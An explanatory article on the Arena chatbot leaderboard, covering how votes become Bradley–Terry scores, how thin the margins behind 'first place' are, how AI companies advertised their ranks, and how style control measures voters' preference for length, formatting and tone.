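# Why AI companies chase first place on the Arena leaderboard, and what the chase has done to chat models

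## How the Arena ranks chatbots and how much first place measures

The Arena is a public website where people compare answers from AI chat models without knowing which company made each model. Their votes determine the ranking of several hundred models. The site began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became LMArena in September 2024 and Arena on 28 January 2026.

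Most tests of AI models use fixed questions with known answers. On the Arena, users ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer. Since 2024, AI companies have cited first place there in product launches, in the press and to investors. How much first place measures depends on how the site turns votes into scores and how far apart the top scores are.

### From a prompt to a vote

A user types a prompt, which can be a question or a request, and two models labeled A and B answer it side by side. The user then votes, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists four options: A, B, a tie, or both bad. Each such comparison is called a battle. The models' names appear right after the vote, and only votes cast before then count, according to the Arena's *FAQ*. Users can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't affect the ranking.

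Users can continue the conversation after they vote. The Arena then draws two new models and gives both of them the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. About 70% of the votes that LMArena analysed in mid-2025 came from first rounds. Counting the later rounds lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the models themselves had not changed. A score therefore depends partly on how the site runs its battles.

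A chatbot's rank also depends on what people ask. In the same data, about 26% of prompts concerned coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and slightly more than half were in English. Nobody checks whether the preferred answer is correct.

The Arena cleans the votes before it counts them. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter from July 2025 that thins out prompts people submit repeatedly, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another drops conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name. In May 2026 the site began to count battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if earlier answers in the chat came from the same company. The Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

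### From votes to a score

A plain percentage of battles won would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength number. The difference between two numbers yields the chance that one competitor beats the other. In Arena points the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

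Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or 91% of the votes, and a 100-point lead means 64%. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same 64% figure in *RSI Arena* for their own voting site, which they modeled on the Arena. Leads add up. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should take about 76% of the votes against C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

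The Arena chooses the scores that make the votes it collected most probable. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the calculation as a logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle is one row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a record of which side won. Huang and colleagues count a tie or a "both bad" as half a win for each side, so a predicted "share of votes" on their site includes those halves.

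Many people still call the result an Elo score, after the chess rating that the site used at first. Elo ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects them. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, noted in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the ratings had varied considerably under this method. It first tried to fix this by shuffling the battles into 1,000 different orders and recalculating. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once, so their order has no effect.

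Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so the Arena has to fix the scale at some point. In its mid-2025 analysis, it set the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. The scores do reflect large improvements. When the Arena released its full ranking history, it reported that the average score of the top five models had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in spring 2026. Under the scoring formula, a leading model from 2026 should win well over 90% of its battles against a leading model from 2023. The scores are less useful for comparing models released around the same time.

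### Error margins and tied ranks

The Arena prints a confidence interval, such as ±5, beside each score because a different sample of votes would have produced slightly different scores. The example published with LMArena's ranking code sets these intervals at the usual 95% level. They shrink as votes come in. The intervals account only for chance variation in the sample, so an interval of ±3 is no evidence that the voters judged well or that they resemble a company's customers.

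Since November 2025, the Arena has given every model a unique rank, which is the number that goes into press releases, and a "rank spread" in the column to its right. The spread runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst, both calculated from the intervals. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have an upper end above the lower end of the model's own. Two models are tied if their spreads overlap.

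Even the intervals, which estimate how much the scores would vary with new votes, may make the order look firmer than it is. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests whether removing a small, chosen fraction of the existing votes could change the order, and finds that it can. This is a worst case, since chance would rarely remove just those votes, but it shows that a few people's votes can decide which model ranks first.

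### The board of 9 to 15 November 2026

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) published the Arena's main text ranking for that week. The last column below applies the formula to that ranking.

| Rank | Model (company) | Arena score | Votes | Predicted share for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 50.6% |
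| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ±6 | 15,793 | 52.7% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 1497 ±5 | 26,806 | 54.2% |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 1485 ±10 | 3,995 | 55.9% |

These scores almost certainly include style control, an adjustment in which the Arena estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect. Huang and colleagues report that style control has been on by default since May 2025, and IT之家 gives no sign of having used the unadjusted scores, which the Arena also publishes. The percentages in the table therefore apply to two answers of similar length and layout. The split can differ in real battles, where one answer may be much longer.

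Gemini 4 Carbon entered the list that week and took first place. It leads Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, so it should win about 506 of every 1,000 votes between the two. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gap is 4 points give or take 11, and Carbon's share could be anywhere between 49% and 52%. Distinguishing 50.6% from 50% would take close to 30,000 direct battles between these two models, even with no ties. Carbon had 4,273 votes in total, spread over its opponents. IT之家 reported that Carbon had reached the top and that the two models count as joint first.

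The result for third place is less clear. Carbon's interval reaches down to 1516 and Muse Wonder's reaches up to 1517, so on these rounded figures Carbon's rank spread is first to third. The Arena's rule is cautious, because two models' intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between them is probably real. The gap here of 15 points, give or take about 12, is probably real, but it amounts to only 22 extra votes in every 1,000.

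Further down the list, the ranks exaggerate the gaps between models even more. Claude Opus 5.5 is fourth, and the four Anthropic models in places five to eight are all within 6 points of it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 24th, but it should still win about 44% of its battles against the leader, and by the Arena's own rule it could be as high as ninth. Moonshot's older Kimi K3 is four places higher, in 20th with 1487 points, but the predicted vote between the two Kimi models is 50.3% to 49.7%.

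The ranking is still more than noise. The 41-point gap between Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro is well outside the margin of error, and a company might reasonably care about a 56% to 44% split over millions of conversations. But a reader who sees only "number one" can't tell whether the gap in quality is large, tiny, or too small for the votes to detect.

### Many lists, and models under code names

The Arena also has more than one first place. Its text leaderboard shows an "Overall" ranking by default, but the Arena also ranks models separately on coding, mathematics, creative writing and other kinds of prompt. In November 2025 it added an "Expert" ranking, built from the 5.5% of prompts it classed as the most demanding, and eight rankings for occupational fields such as law and medicine. Separate rankings cover images, video, web search and web development.

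Rankings can differ considerably between lists. In the November week, no OpenAI model was in the top ten for text, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was fifth for web development. Gemini 4 Carbon, first for text, was fourth for web development, 70 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which fits the Bradley–Terry model to Arena votes, objects to using a single overall list. An overall score averages over whatever the site's visitors asked, and a law firm or a programmer may want something quite different from the average visitor.

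First place also means only that a model ranks above the others listed that week. Claude Fable 5.2 was not yet on the text ranking when Carbon took the lead. The Arena added Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 19 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

Companies can enter an unreleased model in battles under a code name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which appeared as "summit" before its launch in August 2025. Under the rules in the Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one of the two models in every battle must be publicly available. The Arena tests the unreleased model until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, and sends the result privately to the company. The company may withdraw the model early, and it may test several versions before releasing any. The consequences of allowing this became public in spring 2025.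 If the company releases a model it has tested, the Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in.

A score based on about a thousand votes is still imprecise. On the web development list, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,215 votes and an interval of ±21. On the text list of that November week, an interval of ±20 around a score of 1500 would have stretched from third place to below 28th. New models attract the most attention in their first days on the list, when their scores are least certain.

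### A stand-in for quality

People want a chat model to give accurate, useful help, while the Arena records which of two answers a visitor liked better on the spot. When companies pursue a high Arena score as if it were the goal, the score becomes a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. A company that trains its models to win Arena battles may therefore gain points without making the models more useful.

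Visitors can prefer an inaccurate answer even when no company is trying to raise its score, because they often don't know the correct answer to the question they asked. In July 2026 the Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models on the factual accuracy of their answers as well as on votes, presumably because votes alone don't reliably measure accuracy.

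## 2023 to 2024: first place becomes launch news

The Arena grew out of an attempt by Berkeley students to show that their chatbot, Vicuna, was better than a similar one from Stanford. Wei-Lin Chiang and other students built Vicuna in early 2023 by training Meta's open model LLaMA on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. According to Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile of the founders on an investor's website, they first let ChatGPT judge the answers but found the method not rigorous enough. So they let strangers vote. Chiang said on the Latent Space podcast (*In the Arena*) that this way the community would decide which model was better, "not us arguing our model is better".

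The first ranking, published on 3 May 2023, covered nine open models and 4,700 votes, and Vicuna led it with 1169 points. A week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) put OpenAI's GPT-4 first with 1274, Anthropic's Claude second with 1224 and Vicuna fourth. The top two were closer than they looked, since Claude had won 32 of their 66 direct battles that didn't end in a tie.

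Versions of GPT-4 then held first place for more than ten months, which gave reporters little to write about. Fewer people visited the site after its launch, and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who joined a few months in to work on the statistics, recalled that nobody could tell whether it would become a standard test. By December 2023 LMSYS had collected 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. The organisers told Latent Space that competition between AI companies then drew attention to the leaderboard, because "always number one is number one".

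### January to April 2024: the lead changes hands

In an early case of a company advertising its rank, Google publicized second place for its chatbot, Bard. A new version of Bard had entered the list in late January 2024 with 1215 points, behind GPT-4 Turbo with 1249. Google announced the position on "the independent lmsys leaderboard", as many people then called the Arena, in a post on X reproduced in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* (2024). Google's Oriol Vinyals called human evaluation "far superior" and said it felt good that Bard had climbed so high, The Decoder (2024) reported.

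Some of the press went further than Google had. Marketing AI Institute headlined its article *Google Bard Now Surpasses GPT-4*, though the text concedes that Bard still trailed GPT-4 Turbo. Bard ran on Gemini Pro, but Synthedia's *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* noted that the version of Gemini Pro Google sold to developers ranked only ninth, with 1122 points. A developer who bought Gemini Pro because of Bard's rank would have got a model that scored 93 points lower. Synthedia attributed the difference to Bard's tuning for chat.

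Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 to take first place on 26 March 2024. The developer Nick Dobos wrote "The king is dead" that day, in a post that ForkLog (2024) quotes, and the technology site Ars Technica put the phrase in its headline. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), whose blog collects his notes on the Arena from March 2024 onward, told Ars Technica that the best available models now came from a vendor other than OpenAI. The votes don't support a claim that broad, since they recorded which answers visitors preferred. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) shows the ranking in a screenshot but doesn't mention the size of the lead in the text. It also reports that Anthropic's small model Haiku did about as well as the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the price, which probably mattered more to buyers.

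By 12 April a new version of GPT-4 was back in first place. Claude 3 Opus still led on prompts of more than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so people who worked with long documents had reason to ignore the new ranking.

### Spring 2024: models under code names

The Arena began to test unreleased models in March 2024. On 29 April visitors noticed one called "gpt2-chatbot" that carried no company's name. Willison found its answers comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's and sometimes better, and called the lack of information "both entertaining and infuriating". People had it draw unicorns and program the game Snake, and compared the results on X. *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (The Decoder, 2024) cites the model's strong performance and hints about how it splits text into tokens as evidence that OpenAI was involved.

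OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the guessing by posting that he had a soft spot for "gpt2". Tom's Guide's *What is GPT2?* (2024) points out that he had first typed "GPT-2", the name of an old OpenAI model, and then edited the post to match the mystery model's name. On 7 May an error message revealed that the model was OpenAI's. By then two successors, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", had appeared. Visitors could no longer select the model by name, so anyone curious had to keep starting battles until it came up by chance. ZDNET's *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?* explained how to do this. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, after two weeks of coverage of a product that had no official name, price or release date.

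The Arena benefited too. Angelopoulos told Quinn that traffic "basically went 10X" and that many of the new users stayed. (Quinn calls the model a preview of "ChatGPT 4", but the timing fits GPT-4o.) Chiang concluded from the test that OpenAI's researchers "cared about the leaderboard". Such previews became routine. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models by April 2025.

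The site's rules also helped companies plan their announcements. Companies got the results of code-named tests privately. For a model already on the market, a company could ask LMSYS to send it the score a day before publishing it, under the policy that LMSYS (2024) last updated on 31 May. A company could therefore know before its rivals that it was about to take first place.

### August 2024: a keynote and a reply

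At the start of August, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place with 1300 points, after a week of testing and more than 12,000 votes. OODA Loop reported scores of 1286 for GPT-4o and 1271 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and wrote of "shockwaves" in the technology world. In *Google claims the #1 chatbot spot*, Cheung (2024) called the lead "a whopping 14 points" and asked whether Google had become the new leader in AI. Under the scoring formula, a model with a 14-point lead is expected to win 52 out of 100 votes against the second-place model.

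Rick Osterloh, who ran Google's devices business, opened the Made by Google keynote on 13 August by announcing that Gemini 1.5 Pro topped the leaderboard, according to DailyAI's *Gemini Live voice released and new ChatGPT-4o tops LMSYS* (2024). The event presented Pixel phones and a voice assistant, but the model in first place was an experimental one that Google offered to developers.

Gemini lost the lead a day later to a new version of ChatGPT-4o, which had collected over 11,000 votes on the Arena during the previous week under the name "anonymous-chatbot". It scored 1314, 17 points ahead of Gemini, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). A 17-point lead again means winning about 52 votes out of 100, though the new model also came first or tied for first in all seven categories that DailyAI listed.

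DailyAI thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence, since OpenAI often seemed to announce things around rivals' events. This is a guess about motive, but a reasonable one, because the test had run during the week before the keynote and the site's rules let OpenAI see its own result first.

### Two launch texts, line by line

OpenAI cited the Arena in the first paragraph of *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), its 18 July announcement of a small, cheap model. It wrote that the model scores 82% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and "currently outperforms GPT‑4 on chat preferences in LMSYS leaderboard", and gave the price in the next sentence.

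According to a footnote, "GPT-4" meant a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the model that beat it was "an earlier version of GPT-4o mini". The votes were therefore for a different version from the one on sale. OpenAI didn't explain how the two versions of GPT-4o mini differed.

The phrase "chat preferences" is fair because it identifies the kind of contest. But OpenAI left out the model's Arena score, rank and margin, the error range, the number of votes, and which models ranked above it. It also didn't say whether the comparison came from the overall list or a category. But it did give percentages to one decimal place for its other tests further down the page, next to those of Google's and Anthropic's small models.

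News sites repeated the claim with less and less of its context. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4o mini surpasses Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Haiku* kept the sentence almost word for word but dropped the footnote. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, also left out the leaderboard, reporting only OpenAI's statement that the model outperformed GPT-4 "on chat preferences". In *GPT-4o mini AI model*, the small Indian site The Tatva mistook the footnote mark for part of GPT-4's name and reported a victory over "GPT-4.1", which OpenAI didn't release until the following year.

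Elon Musk's company xAI gave the Arena more space in *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), published on the same day as Google's keynote. The opening paragraph discloses that "an early version" of Grok-2 had been on the leaderboard as "sus-column-r" and says "it is outperforming both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-Turbo." Two paragraphs later, xAI made the claim broader by dropping the version names, saying the model "outperforms both Claude and GPT-4". The difference mattered in August 2024 because GPT-4 Turbo was no longer OpenAI's best model.

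xAI's prose names only the rivals that Grok-2 had beaten. The models ahead of it appeared in a chart. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk drops Grok 2* noticed that the chart put ChatGPT-4o and Gemini in front, and Wccftech's *Elon Musk Takes Aim At OpenAI & Releases Latest Grok 2* read off ChatGPT-4o's 1,314 points. To its credit, xAI did state that it meant the overall score, and it published a second chart of win rates against individual models. Its text has no margin, no error range and no vote count, and like OpenAI it left open how the tested version differed from the released one.

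The coverage was less accurate than the announcement. Beebom's headline was *Elon Musk’s Grok-2 Beta Launched; Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini*, but the article itself ranked the model third, behind ChatGPT and Gemini. VentureBeat wrote that Grok-2 and its smaller version outperformed all other models on eight standard tests. In the table that xAI had published, Grok-2 came first on only one of the eight, a test of visual mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on six and GPT-4o on four.

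### November 2024: three changes in eight days

On 14 November, Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 tied with the latest ChatGPT-4o for first place after a week of testing and about 6,000 votes. The Arena's announcement called it "joint #1". Tom's Guide left the tie out of its headline, *Google drops new Gemini model and it goes straight to the top*, and its opening paragraph described Gemini as "toppling" GPT-4o, although a later paragraph said Gemini had matched it. A new ChatGPT-4o took the lead on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with Gemini-Exp-1121.

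For the public, these releases were mostly news of the rank, and hardly product launches in the usual sense. Gemini-Exp-1114 wasn't in the Gemini app or on its website, and people could use it only through Google's tool for developers. Willison noted that both experimental Geminis accepted just 32,000 tokens of input, far less than other Gemini models. He also complained that the names were all bad, and they do suggest that Google wasn't addressing ordinary customers. The speed of the exchange fed a suspicion that companies were testing many variants in parallel and releasing the winner. That suspicion became a public dispute in spring 2025.

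### Why a rank made good marketing

Much of the leaderboard's appeal was that chatbots were hard to compare in any other way. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that by autumn 2024 several models were at about the same level and that it was hard for any individual to tell which was better. Companies also published charts of other results, but The Peak's *Benchmarks are the latest frontier of AI hype* described these as percentages on tests with "weird and inscrutable names" such as HellaSwag. In July 2024 Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards wrote that such tests don't convey what it is like to use a chatbot. He recommended votes on sites like the Arena as a better guide, an approach he called "vibemarking".

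The Arena also looked independent. Google called it that in January 2024, The Decoder called it "neutral", and Romero (2024), in *Google Is About to Overtake OpenAI*, wrote that people broadly considered it the best and most objective test. There were good grounds for this view, since university researchers ran the site, voters didn't know whose answer they were reading, and LMSYS published its code. But its independence had limits. LMSYS said the project relied on gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits (free use of companies' models), with "no strings attached". It also needed the companies' cooperation to show visitors unreleased models.

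First place was also simpler to announce than a lead of 14 points, give or take a few, because it fits into a headline and needs no explanation. Companies ranked lower could often claim first place in a narrower category. In April 2024 Cohere's Command R+ was sixth overall, but Willison's "big news" was that it was the highest-ranked model whose weights anyone could download. In July Google's Gemma 2 held a similar title while in 12th place.

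Code names added suspense, and the organisers noticed that visitors who spotted a new model would ask whether it was "strawberry", the rumoured name of an OpenAI project. They gave a technical reason for the tests, that AI companies struggle to evaluate their own models and need outside help. xAI's launch announcement supports this. The company wrote that its own staff also chose between pairs of answers, under written guidelines covering instruction-following and factual accuracy, so public votes were a natural extension of work it already did. Altman's posts make it fairly safe to infer that OpenAI also meant its spring 2024 previews as publicity. There is less evidence for the other companies, though xAI did put its model's code name in the first paragraph of its announcement.

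### The doubt about developers, and the organisers' answer

Many people who used these models for work, especially programmers, preferred ones that did poorly on the main list. Claude was the usual example. In mid-November 2024, OpenAI and Google held the top five places and xAI was the next company on the list, so Claude ranked seventh at best. A month later, the Arena's organisers opened a separate list for web development, where visitors compared working web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led it with 1213 points, and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 was second with 1017.

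A 196-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about three votes in four, a far larger lead than any that had made news that year. The test was narrow. Willison found that the site instructed every model to build its page with the same few programming tools, even when he asked for something else. Still, the result shows that the programmers had a point, and that the main list did not reflect a large difference in quality that mattered to them.

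The Arena's organisers told the Latent Space podcast that visitors asked more about coding than the general public would, and that "we represent the people that come and vote". They defended the Arena on the grounds that many requests, such as for a good email or story, have no correct answer, so someone has to say which version they like better. LMSYS argued in its 2024 paper that live votes reflect real use more accurately than fixed tests do, but conceded that human preferences are "noisy". When the podcast's hosts raised voters' known liking for long answers, the organisers agreed that people are biased and said it was unclear whether that was good or bad. They saw their job as describing preferences, without judging them. LMArena made a stronger claim in 2025, calling human preferences "essential to building better AI".

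This is a good defence of collecting the votes but a weaker one of how companies used them, because a customer who reads that one model "outperforms" another will probably think of accuracy or skill. OpenAI at least wrote "on chat preferences". xAI's only hint that it was reporting preferences was the phrase "overall Elo score", a chess term that means very little to someone choosing a chatbot.

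## August 2024 to spring 2025: what length, formatting and tone are worth in votes

At the end of August 2024, the Arena's organisers asked in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* why GPT-4o mini did so well and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested it should. Their explanation was that visitors vote partly on an answer's length and markdown formatting (headers, bullet lists and bold text). They introduced style control to separate these effects from the rest of a model's score.

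### How style control works

For each battle, style control adds four numbers to the logistic regression that produces the scores. They measure how the two answers differ in length (in tokens), headers, lists and bold text.

For each feature, the Arena divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(A − B) / (A + B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, because a reader would hardly notice a 20-token gap between two long answers. If answer A has 40 tokens and answer B has 20, the result is 20/60, or 0.33. With 520 tokens against 500, it is 20/1,020, or 0.02. The Arena then rescales each feature by its standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies between battles. This makes one unit of length a fairly typical difference between two answers. Huang and colleagues, who use the same method, confirm this scaling.

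The regression estimates a strength for every model and a coefficient for every style feature at the same time. With the coefficients of August 2024, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and the four words stand for the rescaled differences in style.

The method can separate style from strength because the same two models meet many times, with answers of varying length. Suppose one of them wins 60% of the battles in which it gives the longer answer and 50% of those in which it gives the shorter one. Its strength is the same in both cases, so the regression attributes the difference to length. The Arena's team describes the purpose of the adjusted score in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) with a question: "What would the preference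 be if everyone has the same style?"

### What length is worth

Multiplying a coefficient by 400/ln 10, or about 174, turns it into Arena points. The last column below shows how often an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature should beat an answer from an equally strong model that is otherwise the same in style.

| Feature | Coefficient | Arena points | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
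| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50.5% |

Length counts eight times as much as lists and more than three times as much as all the formatting together. Its 43 points are about three times the lead Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had when it took first place that month. If length itself earns these votes, a model could have climbed from well behind to first place just by writing longer answers. The 43 points are for a typical difference in length, one standard deviation, but the post doesn't give that in tokens, so we can't calculate how many points an extra paragraph adds.

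The low coefficients for formatting need careful interpretation because long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, which makes the effects of length and formatting hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Leaving out formatting raised the coefficient for length only from 0.249 to 0.267. Most of the apparent effect of formatting when length is left out therefore overlaps with the effect of length.

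### Five models in sixth place

The Arena still allowed ties in 2024, and five models shared sixth place on the overall list before the adjustment. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to 18th. The table shows the ranks of these five models and four others when LMSYS controlled for length, formatting or both.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
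| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 17 | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Two launch claims from that summer look weaker with style control. GPT-4o mini still ranked above the GPT-4 version that OpenAI had compared it with, but its lead shrank from eleven places to two. xAI had advertised Grok-2's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that lead disappeared. Sonnet ranked fourth and Grok-2 fifth, though one place is too little to show that Sonnet was better.

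A small coefficient can still move a model a long way. Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus only two places, but controlling for formatting raised it eight, probably because it used much less formatting than the models ranked near it. Scores in the middle of the list are also close together, so a few points can move a model several places.

On the Arena's separate list for hard prompts, the adjustment put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a tie for first place and moved GPT-4o mini from fourth to 11th. Claude's new rank was closer to what programmers had been saying about it.

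### Tone matters a little, emoji hardly at all

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to tone and emoji. Newer models on the Arena sounded more emotional than older ones, and the team suspected that this influenced voters as much as length and layout did. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model sort the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore what the user had written.

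Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them and prefer the one that does.

The 64% overstates the value of a cheerful tone, because the comparison doesn't control for anything else. Cheerful answers may also have been longer or come from better models. In the regression, which controls for the model, length and formatting, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, against 0.238 for length. Tone mattered about as much as headers or lists, and far less than length.

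The emoji coefficient was −0.004, effectively zero, which contradicts the team's suspicion. But emoji often accompany a cheerful tone, which the regression counts separately, so the result means that adding emoji to an already cheerful answer wins no extra votes.

Controlling for tone and emoji as well as style moved xAI's Grok-3 and the test version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down, and Claude 3.7 up. Chen and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Liu (2026) included a sycophancy score in a blog analysis of later Arena votes and found no significant link between that score and winning. But the score was based on surface features of the text, so it probably missed subtler cases, such as a model accepting a user's mistaken premise.

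### Longer answers may also be better

The main weakness of style control, as LMSYS acknowledged, is that the data are observational. Nobody assigned the answers their lengths, so a longer one may have won because it was more complete. On a reasoning question, for example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression accounts for how good each model is in general, but not for how good a particular answer is.

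LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials on length and formatting. In 2026, *What Wins a Vote?* by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent still called for an experiment that varies an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. The paper's own study of 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, is also observational.

Their results suggest that completeness is part of the explanation. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45%, compared with only 6% among longer answers. This is consistent with voters wanting enough information and caring less about length once they have it.

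Another possible explanation is that better models simply write more, and Liu's analysis offers some evidence on this. It uses about 98,000 of the 140,000 battles that LMArena (2025) collected between 17 April and 25 July that year. Using 11 features of the text and no information about content, Liu's method ranked a winning answer above a losing one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest feature. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the method's success rate fell to 58.5% and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%.

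So part of the apparent preference for length in Liu's data was probably a preference for better models. This objection applies less to the Arena's coefficient of 0.249, because the Arena's regression already accounts for each model's strength. A method that is right 58.5% of the time leaves most of what decides a close vote unexplained, so Liu goes too far in concluding that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant".

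Huang and colleagues came somewhat closer to an experiment in autumn 2026. They had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, let people vote on the results, and gave the agents the votes for a second round of training. The lowest-rated model had often given very short answers. After the second round, its median answer went from 61 tokens to 508, and it went from 207 points behind a fixed reference model to 35 behind, even with style control.

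The median answer from the model trained by GPT-6 Astra instead fell from 519 tokens to 305. With style control, the model stayed level with the reference model, but without style control its deficit grew from 21 points to 93. The training also changed the content of the answers, and there were few votes, so this isn't a clean test of length. But it shows how a ranking without style control can penalise a developer for making a model more concise.

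### How much the weights vary

Studies on other sites also found that voters favour longer and more formatted answers, but the results differ on which feature matters most. The four sets of coefficients below come from versions of the Arena's method.

| Feature | LMSYS, August 2024 | Chen and colleagues, April 2025 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
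| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The two Arena estimates are nearly the same. Huang and colleagues' estimates vary a lot between rounds, which is unsurprising with only 795 votes in the first and 1,096 in the second. The first-round value for length could lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.37. The pattern is clearer in simple counts, where the longer answer won 72% of the first-round votes that had a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were almost the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long.

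On the French site, one standard deviation of extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, compared with 8% for length and 17% for a more varied vocabulary. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers, without dividing it by their sum. The effect of bold text fell from 16% in votes after a single question to 3% in longer conversations. Readers may rely less on layout once they have seen more of what a model can do, but visitors choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

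Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which people vote during their ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, from first place to fourth. Controlling for formatting alone left Gemini first but lifted OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often sent plain text. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, though slower models may also give better answers.

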